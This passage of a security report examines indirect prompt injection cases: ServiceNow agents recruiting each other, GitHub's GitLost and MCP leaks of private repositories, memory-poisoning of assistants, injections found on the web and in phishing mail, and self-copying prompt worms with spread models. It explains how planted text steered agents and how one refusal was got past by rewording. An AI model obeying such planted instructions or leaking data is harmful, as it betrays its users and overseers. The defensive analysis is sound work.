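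But these customers had not defined any boundaries. They had published some agents, and the software had formed the team and marked its members as discoverable. A warning in the documentation helps administrators who already suspect a problem and go looking. It does little for those who have never heard of agent discovery, and they are the ones a default affects most. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance of May 2026 lists "design and configuration risks" as a separate category alongside "privilege risks", so the agencies behind it evidently regard settings as a security matter.

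AppOmni's case also has a gap. The discovery settings were defaults, but Costello writes that the attacks succeed only when the agents' tools run without human approval, which he treats as a setup choice. "Unsafe by default" is therefore a fair description of how the instruction spread from agent to agent, but less clearly a fair description of the whole theft.

AppOmni also has a commercial interest in the result. On 19 November, the day it published the test, AppOmni (2025) announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents and blocks suspicious actions. Costello's article recommends AgentGuard several times, and his remark that companies not closely examining their settings are "likely already at risk" supports the case for buying it. The announcement counts 8,400 organisations as ServiceNow customers, including 85% of the Fortune 500, but does not give the number that use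 AI agents. AppOmni's commercial interest casts little doubt on the test itself, since ServiceNow agreed that its product works this way.

### Supervised execution and separate teams

Costello's main recommendation is supervised execution for any tool that can read or change records or send email. In the ticket test, the administrator who asked for a ticket to be categorised would then have been asked to approve copying text from another ticket into it. An attentive administrator would probably refuse, but human approval is a limited safeguard because it depends on that attention.

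Supervision also takes time. According to ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent*, a supervised tool needs input from a person while the agent runs, and an autonomous tool doesn't. If an agent sets the category on 300 tickets a day through a supervised tool, somebody has to approve 300 changes, which may take as long as sorting the tickets by hand. Agents that start automatically, for example when a ticket arrives at night, would have to wait for someone to come in. A company could save time by letting an agent do routine reading autonomously and supervising only the tools that write or send. That would have prevented the copying in the test, but not the reading of the closed ticket.

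If an agent has any autonomous tool, a system setting can make it run all its tools autonomously, including those an administrator marked as supervised. The setting is off by default, and Costello advises companies to keep it off.

His other structural remedy is to divide the agents into teams, each containing only the agents needed for one kind of task. If the categorising agent and the Record Management agent had been on different teams, the Orchestrator could not have brought them together. Separation works without anyone having to notice a suspicious request, including at night. But planted text could still cause agents to misuse the tools available within their team. Separation also doesn't change the agents' rights, so the categorising agent would still have run as the administrator.

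Separating agents into teams removes the convenience that discovery was meant to provide. If an administrator asks the ticket-sorting agent to correct a record as well, it can't recruit an agent from the other team, so the administrator has to make a second request or have someone build a workflow. Someone also has to review the teams whenever the company publishes a new agent.

Some useful jobs are impossible with separation. ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent* (2026) lists "Process emails for tasks" among the workflows that use the agent. A company that runs this workflow on outside mail deliberately connects strangers' text to an agent that can edit records. For that company, supervising the edits is the more practical of Costello's two remedies.

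### Have the defaults changed?

ServiceNow has changed several defaults since the disclosure, but apparently not the ones that let agents find each other. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI Agents release notes*, updated in March 2026, list no change to automatic teams or discoverable status. Administrators can turn off discoverability for each agent, but ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* (2026) describes the switch only as letting an agent start when the agent matches what a user says. Administrators relying on that description would not learn that the switch also affects requests from other agents.

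The most important change is role masking, which limits an agent's permissions. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that the company introduced it in December 2025 and made it a required part of setting up an agent. A role in ServiceNow is a named bundle of permissions. An administrator gives each agent a list of approved roles, and the agent can use a role only if it is on the list and the user also holds it. If a workflow has its own list, the role must be on that list too, so each list can remove roles but never add any.

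Masking has no effect on agents that run as an AI user, which keep all of that identity's roles. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* lists masking as on by default. ServiceNow warns on the same page that without masking, agents inherit all the user's roles, which may increase the risk of "privilege escalation and accidental data exposure". This is close to Costello's complaint, although ServiceNow had called the behaviour intended. ServiceNow introduced masking within weeks of his article, but he had told the company about the problem earlier, so the timing doesn't show whether his work prompted the change.

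Masking would help more against some of Costello's attacks than others. Suppose an administrator starts an agent whose approved list contains only "itil", the usual role for support staff who handle tickets. The agent loses the administrator role, so it should no longer be able to make anyone else an administrator. It can still read and update tickets, which is all that the copying required. ServiceNow's August 2026 page for the Record management agent lists "itil" as one of the agent's two data access roles. The main test might therefore still work with masking on, unless other rules also closed the second ticket to support staff.

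AppOmni reports that ServiceNow removed that agent from customers' systems in response to the separate flaw, which it fixed in October 2025. By August 2026, the documentation again included an agent of the same name, now with a step in which the user approves changes before the agent makes them. That step would interrupt the copying if ServiceNow's software enforces it, but if it is only an instruction to the language model, planted text might cause the model to skip it.

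ServiceNow has also tightened one default and loosened another. Newly activated systems now deny access to agents unless an administrator allows it, whereas earlier releases allowed access by default. This limits who can start an agent, so it would not have affected a test in which the administrator started it. The December 2025 release that introduced role masking also began turning some agents on automatically for new customers, according to ServiceNow's *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default* (2026). If one of those agents is on a shared team and is discoverable, planted text could recruit it too.

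## GitHub: from a public issue to private code

In the ServiceNow test, the stolen text stayed inside a system that only the company's users could open. On GitHub, a website where companies store and develop software, an agent's ordinary reply may appear on a page that anyone can read. In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, a test in which a post on a public page led an AI agent to publish a file from a private project.

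### Repositories, issues and workflows

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, keeps each software project in a repository, a folder with a record of every change. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people with permission can open a private one. A company usually groups its repositories under one account, called an organisation, and may have both kinds. It might publish a free tool, for example, and keep its payroll software private. Most repositories include a README, a text file that introduces the project.

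An issue is a post on a repository's discussion board, typically to report a bug or ask for a feature. Replies appear underneath as comments. Strangers can usually write issues in a public repository, and companies want them to because users find bugs that staff miss.

In 2026 GitHub introduced Agentic Workflows, which lets teams assign the work of sorting and answering these posts to an AI agent. A team writes the instructions in ordinary English, and GitHub's automation system starts the agent when a chosen event occurs. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude or GitHub's own AI assistant, Copilot. It reads the issue, looks up what it needs and acts without a person's approval, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

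To answer an issue well, the agent may need code stored elsewhere. If the free tool shares a component with the payroll software, the cause of a bug may be in a private repository. A team therefore has a sensible reason to let the agent read repositories other than the one where the issue appeared.

### How the file got out

Levi's *GitLost* describes the workflow that Noma tested. It started when a person or another automation assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and replied with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, both public and private.

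The researchers planted instructions in an issue they wrote to look like a sales executive's request after a customer meeting. The agent started when an automation assigned the issue. It fetched the README from one public and one private repository and posted both in its comment. SiliconANGLE reports that the instructions also covered a third repository, which was public and had no README.

The agent was another confused deputy, but GitLost differs from the Copilot cases in its outbound channel. Aim's researchers had to find a Microsoft service that would relay an image request, whereas Noma's researchers used the comment that the workflow was built to post. GitHub could not simply block these comments, because the agent could not then answer anyone.

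Copilot refused the planted instruction when it stood alone, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), but a small change of wording made the model treat the instruction as part of its current task. Levi had tried repeated variations, and a real attacker could do the same, although each failed attempt would leave an odd-looking issue in public view.

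Noma used its own repositories and knew what was in them, which a stranger would not know. A README is also among the less sensitive files in most projects.

### The same agent with less access

Levi, interviewed for *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, attributes the problem to the agent taking input from a public repository while its permissions covered private ones. The size of the possible loss depends on how much those permissions cover.

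Suppose a company has one public repository, for its free tool, and 40 private ones. A stranger posts an issue that fools the agent. The cases differ only in setup, with the same model and the same issue wording in each.

If the agent can read only the public repository, it can't publish the payroll software's private code. The stranger might still get it to post false advice under the company's name, which could mislead customers.

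If the agent can read all 41 repositories, the same issue puts all 40 private ones at risk, with no extra work by the stranger.

If the agent keeps that access but sends its draft answers to a private page for staff, the planted instructions may still work. Employees may then see text from the payroll repository that they should not see, much as in the ServiceNow test. The stranger sees nothing unless the agent has another way to send data out or an employee posts the draft without checking it.

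| The agent's setup | Private repositories within reach | What the stranger can read afterwards | What the company gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One public repository, public reply | 0 | Only what was already public | Answers that depend on private code |
| All 41 repositories, public reply | 40 | Whatever the agent copies into its comment | Nothing |
| All 41 repositories, reply to staff only | 40 | Nothing, if there is no other outbound channel | Immediate answers to the public |

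One setting in between would let the agent read only the public repository and the one private repository that holds the shared component. The agent could then explain most of the bugs that need private code, and the worst case would be a leak of one private repository instead of 40. A team choosing this setup could ask whether it would mind that component becoming public, since a successful injection might publish it.

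InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra, who advises companies to assume that one well-crafted issue could expose anything an agent can read in a private repository. This advice is about right for an agent that has organisation-wide access and can reply publicly, but too strong for one that cannot publish anything or never reads strangers' posts. InfoQ also reports Noma's recommendations, which include minimum permissions and limits on what an agent may post publicly.

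### The same path in 2025

Before Noma's work, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) described a similar leak through GitHub's MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools, and GitHub's server lets an assistant read issues and files and propose changes.

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant, a security company, set up a public repository and several private ones. They planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. The user then asked Claude Desktop, an assistant running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The assistant read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files) on the public repository. Anyone could read the user's salary, private project names and plan to move to South America.

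The connector could reach the private repositories because it worked through the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, observed that this one connector supplied all three of his conditions for data theft. Invariant Labs found no bug in the connector's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem through server changes alone. It advised customers to restrict an agent to one repository per session and offered a product that enforces this rule.

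The 2025 attack required more from its victim than the 2026 test did. Someone had to ask about the issues, and by default, Claude Desktop required approval for each tool use. The demonstration depended on a user who had chosen to allow all tool use, which Invariant says is common. In the 2026 test, the workflow started automatically, with no user present to approve tool use.

Much of the software was the same, though. Agentic Workflows read from GitHub through the MCP server by default, and mcp.directory's *GitLost* identifies that server as the component that leaked the data in Noma's test.

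In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the connector would scan calls involving public repositories and block exposed secrets, such as passwords and access keys. This matters because a stolen key can give access to other systems. But a scan for keys would not detect other private information, such as a salary or the contents of an ordinary README.

### What GitHub fixed and what it left to customers

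GitHub had anticipated attacks of this kind when it designed Agentic Workflows. Four months before Noma's disclosure, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) stated the assumption that an agent would "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions". The agent therefore has read-only access by default. To post a comment, it submits the text, and a separate job checks and posts it. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes an automatic check at this stage for injections, leaked secrets and malicious code. If that check ran in Noma's test, it let the comment through, possibly because a README with no passwords in it looks much like a helpful answer.

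Another protection filters text by author. In a public repository, GitHub by default removes most outsiders' posts from what the agent's tools return, leaving mainly content from owners, members and invited collaborators. This should keep many planted instructions from reaching the agent.

It is unclear why the filter did not stop Noma's issue. The filter covers what the agent fetches with its tools, so it would miss text that reached the agent another way, such as with the event that started the workflow. It may also have treated the researchers' account as trusted because they owned the repositories. Or the workflow may have used a looser setting. A team that wants an agent to answer the public has to loosen the filter somewhat, and GitHub suggests a lower threshold for sorting community posts.

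A customer chose to give the agent access to private repositories. By default, an agent can read only its own repository and public ones, according to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*. To add private repositories, a customer supplies a token, a digital key that can open either selected repositories or all of them. GitHub therefore has a stronger case than ServiceNow that the customer created the risk, and Expert Insights calls the workflow "misconfigured" in its headline.

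But once the customer has supplied a token, the agent can read everything the token gives access to unless the customer sets a narrower limit. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, recommends preventing unnecessary reads across repositories, yet its sample setting allows access to every repository in the organisation. The agent can't read other organisations' repositories under that setting, but it can still read all 40 private ones in the example. A setting called "current" limits the agent to the repository where it runs, which is close to Invariant's rule.

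Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub had not added the note and did not respond to The Register, another news site. It also says the flaw has no code fix.

A change to GitHub's code complicates that last claim. On 12 July, six days after Noma's report, GitHub merged *feat* (2026), which lets customers opt out of default limits on moving data from private to public repositories. The limits must have been part of the design by then. According to the change's description, one limit restricts an agent to public repositories, overriding the customer's settings, and the other depends on whether the agent is writing somewhere public. Customers can exempt particular tools. They can also switch off both limits entirely, except in strict mode, which GitHub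 describes as the default.

Those limits appear to cover the GitLost path. When they are on, an agent working in a public repository should be unable to read a private README, even if its token grants access. However, the change does not mention GitLost, and GitHub's specification already included the limits, so the timing is weak evidence that Noma prompted them. It is also unclear whether they were active during Noma's test. GitHub does not seem to have announced that it closed the path, so a company with an older workflow would be wise to check its settings.

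Customers make the remaining decisions, choosing what the token can access, whose posts the agent reads and whether to lift the limits. GitHub tells them on the *gh-aw* project's front page to review permissions before using a workflow and warns, "Use it with caution, and at your own risk."

### Has anyone stolen code this way?

No real theft through GitLost is known. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, reported no confirmed exploitation as of September, and Invariant's 2025 demonstration used repositories set up for the purpose. The lack of known victims is slightly more informative here than for Copilot, because the stolen text would appear in a public comment where others could find it. But the product was only months old, so there may have been few workflows to attack.

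Agents have exposed private material on GitHub without GitLost. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the screenshots came from more than 300 organisations and included billing records. The leak appears to have been accidental, with no outsider instructing the agents. Limiting what agents may publish could have prevented it, whereas stricter filtering of strangers' posts would not have.

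## Manipulation seen in real use

Researchers staged all the attacks on Copilot, ServiceNow and GitHub described so far, and nobody has identified a victim of any of them. Outside such tests, people have planted instructions for AI systems on thousands of web pages and in some emails. Few of them seem to have wanted company data. In the clearest cases involving assistants people use at work, ordinary businesses were promoting themselves.

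### Recommendation poisoning

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were planting praise of themselves in the memories of AI assistants, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A company puts a button on its website that offers to summarise the page with AI, or sends a similar link by email. When a reader clicks, the reader's assistant opens with a request already filled in, both to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

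Microsoft's security researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic. They found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. Every request was meant to have a lasting effect on the assistant. The senders were real businesses rather than criminals, and one of them sold security products. The most aggressive requests were attempts to put complete marketing copy into the assistant's memory.

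Microsoft counted distinct requests, so a request sent to a million people counts once. It did not report how many emails were sent, how many links were clicked, or how many assistants saved the note, only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The 50 requests are good evidence that companies are trying this, but almost no evidence of how many memories changed. The count is probably low, because it covers only links in email, and most of the buttons are on websites.

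Microsoft traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, which gives website owners ready-made code for the buttons. The tool's maker told de Wet (*Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, 2026) that the request to remember was never meant to be coercive. That is believable, since websites have long asked readers to bookmark them, but someone who clicks a button for a summary has not agreed to a lasting preference and may never notice it. Microsoft compares the result to adware, which keeps showing people advertisements they did not knowingly accept.

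As in SearchLeak, the outsider's text reaches the assistant as the user's own request, so marking external content as untrusted would not help.

### How one click affects later conversations

A language model by itself keeps nothing between conversations. In an assistant with memory, software saves short notes about the user and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. Microsoft lists three kinds of saved material: preferences, such as a favourite format; background, such as past projects and key contacts; and standing instructions from the user.

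Suppose an employee clicks the summary button on a paper supplier's article about recycling in March, and the assistant saves a note that the supplier is an authority on office purchasing. In June the employee, who has probably forgotten the article, asks which desk chairs to buy. The note is still in the model's input, though the article is not, so the assistant may favour the chairs the supplier sells.

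The note has two advantages for an attacker over a planted email like the one in EchoLeak. If the software adds the note to every conversation, it doesn't have to look relevant to the employee's question. Once saved, the note is also no longer identified as the supplier's text, and according to Microsoft, the assistant treats it as a legitimate preference of the user's.

Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a website might give extra weight to whatever strangers post in that site's comments or forums. The concern is reasonable, but Microsoft reports no case of this happening. Its examples of serious harm are also hypothetical, including one in which a finance chief commits millions to a supplier that the assistant had learned to favour.

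### CoSnitch and lasting changes to memory

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) shows that an outsider could plant instructions in the memory of Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. When a user asked it to summarise a web page the researchers had prepared, Copilot saved their instructions in its memory and returned a normal-looking summary. In one test, they planted the claim that a known software flaw posed no risk. A related weakness let them steal data from connected services after the user clicked a link.

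When an attacker gets into an employee's account, the company normally changes the password, ends all open sessions and sets up the device again. These steps don't remove a note planted in Copilot. According to Varonis, Copilot's notes don't expire, and a planted one stays active in every later conversation until the user finds it in the settings and deletes it.

Varonis reported the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. The EchoLeak repair took half as long. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited the flaw. Microsoft tells customers they need to do nothing to resolve it, which is true of the flaw itself, but a fix that blocks new notes does not necessarily delete old ones. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* advises users to install the fix and check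 Copilot's memory periodically. United Nations University says a manual review and reset is the only reliable way to clear planted notes.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer version of Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. One attack combined lasting memory changes with data theft.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

The public web is the easiest place to look for planted instructions because anyone can search it. In April 2026, Google described a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Google looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, had its Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

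The real manipulation attempts were mostly pranks, self-promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to make an assistant delete the files on its user's computer. Google thought these looked like experiments or pranks too, and it found few of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It also reports a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no starting number, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

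In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched some 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the archive for October 2025. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two other indexes, which list internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387.

More than half of these tried to make an AI system produce junk, such as random numbers. About a quarter tried to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and about a tenth promoted a company, product, website or job applicant. (Some had more than one aim.) Only 13 tried to extract secrets or an assistant's confidential setup instructions.

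In the Common Crawl part of the data, the website's own operator had placed 81% of the instructions, so the typical case is a site owner addressing visiting bots rather than a stranger planting text in a company's mailbox. An AI system that obeys a request not to reuse someone's biography, for example, is hard to call harmful.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models would follow the instructions they had found. They took 100 of these instructions, presented the page containing each one in four formats, and asked 13 models for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received only the page's plain text, and was 0.6% for closed commercial models. In six cases the model warned about the instruction but still followed it.

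Some models failed on the longer formats because the page did not fit into their input, which lowers these rates without making the models any safer. The models also only had to write a summary, so the test could not measure what an agent with tools would have done.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more threatening pages. One advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments, and contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Others tried to make agents buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a stranger's account. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such a page fooling an AI ad reviewer in real use.

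Data destruction made up 14.2% of the aims that Unit 42 detected, second only to irrelevant output at 28.6%. The figure measures intent, so it doesn't show how often data was destroyed. Unit 42 also rates severity by intent, because defenders can rarely see which attempts work. One of the cases it rates "critical" is a hidden comment telling the reader's AI to delete its database, which has no effect on an assistant without database access.

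Unit 42 concludes that attackers are actively using the technique in attacks, while a month later Google saw experiments of limited sophistication. The two findings are compatible, since Unit 42 emphasises what the attackers wanted and Google emphasises how well they carried it out. Forcepoint, another security company, published its own real cases in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

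The web searches would have missed most of what a company has most reason to fear. Common Crawl does not contain mailboxes, ticket queues or pages behind a login. A website can also show its instructions only to particular AI agents, and searches for known phrases miss unusual wording and most other languages. So the 13 attempts to extract secrets are evidence only that data thieves are not leaving crude instructions all over the public web. A thief who wanted one company's contracts would have little reason to post instructions there, because an email would reach the right assistant directly.

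### Hidden instructions in email

Criminals have begun to put instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the email-security company Barracuda analysed in October. Each email had a password-protected attachment as an ordinary lure for the employee, and hidden text for the employee's assistant. If the employee overlooked the email, the assistant's inbox summary might present it as legitimate or urgent.

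Barracuda also describes an invoice email with hidden text instructing the assistant to include in its summary an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. The assistant would not need permission to make payments, because the employee would make the payment. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier details. Phoning the supplier on a known number would help the approver verify the change.

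Barracuda also advises removing hidden text before it reaches an assistant. That would help against much of what Khodayari and colleagues found, 87% of which was invisible to human readers. It would help less with Unit 42's collection, where the most common method, at 37.8%, was visible text.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to carry out these attacks on AI agents. Such tools could make attacks easier and more frequent. They are evidence that criminals are interested in the technique, but provide little evidence of whether it succeeds.

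| Report | Instructions found | Instructions followed | Harm confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 50 distinct requests in 60 days of links | Varied by assistant, no figures | None reported |
| Google | Malicious cases up 32%, no total | Not measured | None reported |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 | 81 of 5,200 test runs | None reported |
| Unit 42 | Percentages by aim, no total | Not measured | None reported |
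| Mascellino, on Barracuda | One campaign of unknown size, and separate examples | Not reported | None reported |

### Why there are so few confirmed cases

The empty last column could mean that serious attacks are rare, that they usually fail, or that they succeed unnoticed. Which of these is true matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to let its assistant read outside mail.

Finding out whether attacks are rare requires counting them in a known amount of traffic. Khodayari and colleagues did this for the web, but Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign it reported was. Microsoft may be best placed to do this for email, since Defender now scans customers' incoming messages for injections. A published rate per million messages, with an estimate of how many injections the detector misses, would be more useful than another striking example.

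There is decent evidence that many attempts fail. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an experiment that invited the public to email an assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and Irarrázaval suspects that weaker models would have done worse.

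The conditions also unusually favoured the defence. The assistant had instructions not to answer emails, so most attackers could learn nothing from a failure. After about 500 messages, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Obvious attacks also made it more suspicious of later emails in the same batch, until Irarrázaval changed the setup to handle each email separately. An office assistant is more likely to receive one planted email among fifty genuine ones. A better test would run instructions found in real mail against the assistant the recipients were using, with the same settings and tools.

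Poor records are the hardest explanation to rule out. An investigator has to connect the outside text that entered the assistant with what the assistant did next and with any loss that followed. For recommendation poisoning, Microsoft suggests searching emails, Teams messages and click records for links to AI assistants that contain words about memory or trust. A match shows that an employee received or clicked such a link, but not that the assistant saved anything. The search tool also goes back only 30 days, while a saved note may first affect a purchase months later.

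CoSnitch left even less evidence. Varonis writes that the memory change left no log entry that security software would flag, and that the only record was in the user's memory settings. Deleting suspicious notes is sensible, but it also destroys that record, so a company that suspects an attack should copy the notes first. It would help if assistants recorded when they saved each note and which page or message they were reading at the time.

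A company can measure how good its records are by planting ten harmless, marked instructions known to affect its assistant and counting how many its security team can trace afterwards. If the team traces nine, a year without any real findings is fairly reassuring. If it traces only one, it would have about a 35% chance of missing all of ten real attacks (0.9^10), so finding none would be very weak evidence that none had occurred.

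## Experiments with messages that copy themselves

A worm spreads without further work by the attacker because each affected assistant writes the next copy, as in Greshake and colleagues' mock email application of 2023. The attacks on Copilot, ServiceNow and GitHub did not copy themselves, so the attacker would have had to plant the text again to reach another company. Three studies from 2024 measured how far self-copying messages could spread among email assistants, in groups of cooperating agents and in a simulated population of about a million.

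### Morris II: email assistants

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, named their worm Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. They built their own email assistant and tested it on a public archive of emails from Enron, an American energy company. The test used the mailboxes of 20 employees, each with 100 real emails and one that the researchers had planted. The assistant, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, drafted replies, expanded short drafts and wrote new emails from a subject line. For each task it searched the mailbox and added related emails to the model's input, much as Copilot does in its grounding step.

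The planted email made the model copy that email into the draft, along with private details from the employee's other mail. If the employee sent the draft to a colleague with the same assistant, the colleague's mailbox would also contain a copy. With 20 emails in the input, about one in five replies and expanded drafts contained both the copy and private data.

That one-in-five rate depends heavily on the small mailboxes, so it is weak evidence for what would happen in an ordinary office mailbox. An assistant that picked 20 of 101 emails at random would include the planted one about 20% of the time. With 10,000 emails, the chance would be 0.2%. Real searches aren't random, though, and an attacker can write an email to look relevant, as in EchoLeak.

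Cohen and colleagues also passed the planted email along chains of 20 employees. They put the email into the input every time, so the results don't show whether the search would have found it. Up to the eleventh employee, over 90% of drafts contained the copy and some private data. By the twentieth, that share had dropped to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the email almost every time through all 20 steps, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell to 64%.

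The original version of the study, which used 50 emails from one researcher's account, showed a trade-off between retrieving the planted text and copying it. With 5 to 15 emails in the input, Gemini Pro copied the text perfectly, but the search found it only 5% to 10% of the time. With 35 or more, the search usually found it, but the model copied it at most 30% of the time. The message spread fastest between these ranges, once in every two to five emails received. The trade-off limited the spread much less in Cohen and colleagues' later tests, where Gemini 1.5 Flash still copied reliably for eleven steps with 100 emails in its input.

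The least realistic assumption is that employees would send the drafts, which contained the planted instructions in plain view, followed by a list of private information. Anyone who read such a draft would probably delete it. The worm is much more plausible if the assistant sends replies automatically. The experiment also depended on the recipients using the same application and on that application storing incoming mail for later searches.

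Even a successful Morris II would not have delivered the data to the attacker. The planted text changed what the emails said but could not change who received them, so the private details went to whoever the employee was writing to. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the attacker's aim as embarrassing people or spreading spam.

They also built a detector that compares the model's input with its output and looks for signs of copying. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. At that rate, a company whose assistants write 10,000 emails a day would get about 150 false alarms daily.

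### Prompt Infection: cooperating agents

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested cooperating agents that used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both in fixed chains and in simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents. The planted text spread even when the agents did not share all their messages with one another.

The agents in the towns had memories, and software scored each memory to decide which to retrieve. Whether the planted message kept spreading or died out depended on this scoring. The mailbox search served the same purpose in Morris II, but a designer may find a scoring rule easier to control. If a language model assigns the scores, planted text can influence them. A fixed rule that gives outsiders' text a low score would avoid this, but an assistant using it might also fail to retrieve a supplier's prices.

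Lee and Tiwari propose labelling messages from other agents so the receiving model is less likely to mistake them for the user's. The label substantially reduced the spread when combined with other safeguards. Their towns contained only simulated agents, so no employee could notice a strange message, and both models are now old.

### Agent Smith: a large simulated population

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used an altered image instead of text. Most of the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images and text. In each round, software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and stored the image. The altered image made agents choose it again and produce a harmful sentence the researchers picked in advance.

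With 256 agents and the image in one album, over 99% of the agents had produced the sentence at least once by round 24. In the largest run, with about a million agents, nearly all were affected within 27 to 31 rounds.

The million-agent run started with the image in 1,024 albums, to save computing costs, although the paper's title and summary suggest that a single image in one album is enough. By the paper's own equation, starting from one album would have added at least about 14 rounds, but the message would still have reached nearly every agent.

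A more serious limitation is that ordinary prompt injection failed in this setting. Gu and colleagues tried planted text and instructions written inside an image, and neither affected any agent. Their altered image worked because they computed it using the model's internals, which outsiders don't have access to for a closed commercial model. The random pairing of agents was also unrealistic, since agents in a company mostly deal with the same few others, and many never exchange images.

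### When a message keeps spreading

A self-copying message needs four things to happen in turn:

- The assistant's software retrieves the message.
- The model follows it.
- The model's output preserves it well enough to work again.
- Another agent receives that output and is able to act on it.

The chances of each step multiply, so one unlikely step can be enough to stop the spread. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software retrieves the message for 20% of emails and that the model follows and copies it in 90% of those cases. Employees send one in ten of the resulting drafts without reading them, and half the recipients have an assistant that can act on the text. Then 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.009, or about one newly affected assistant for every 111 emails. If the assistant sends its drafts automatically, the rate rises to about one for every 11 emails.

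*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for when a message spreads. If each contact passes the message on with probability p, it tends to spread when agents interact with more than 1/p others. In the example, an affected assistant would have to write more than 111 emails before someone removed the planted text, or more than 11 with automatic sending.

Gu and colleagues describe the same balance over time with an equation:

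dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here c is the share of agents that carry the message, β is the chance that a carrier passes it on in a conversation, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. The message can spread to a new agent only when a carrier asks the question and a non-carrier answers, which happens in a share c(1 − c) of the pairs. This is divided by two because there are half as many pairs as agents. The last term accounts for the carriers that lose the message.

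The share stops changing when new cases equal recoveries, which happens at c = 1 − 2γ/β. If β is at most 2γ, the message dies out, no matter how many agents carried it at the start.

If β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the number of carriers grows by about 30% a round while carriers are still rare (0.8/2 − 0.1), and their share eventually settles at 75% (1 − 0.2/0.8). If γ is 0.5 instead, carriers lose the message faster than they pass it on, so their number falls by at least 10% a round and the message disappears.

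Sending messages automatically raises β, the transmission rate, because every copy goes out. Requiring approval lowers β to the extent that approvers catch the copies. Clearing stored content more often raises γ, the recovery rate. Shared memory speeds the spread, because one stored copy can reach several agents. It also hinders recovery, because an agent can pick the message up again from the shared store after someone clears its own notes.

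| Change to the first case | β | γ | Share affected in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 | 75% |
| Approvers catch half of the copies | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Approvers catch three-quarters of the copies | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Stored content clears three times as fast | 0.8 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Stored content clears five times as fast | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0% |

Imperfect approval can therefore stop the spread, but a careless approver who catches half the copies still leaves half the agents affected.

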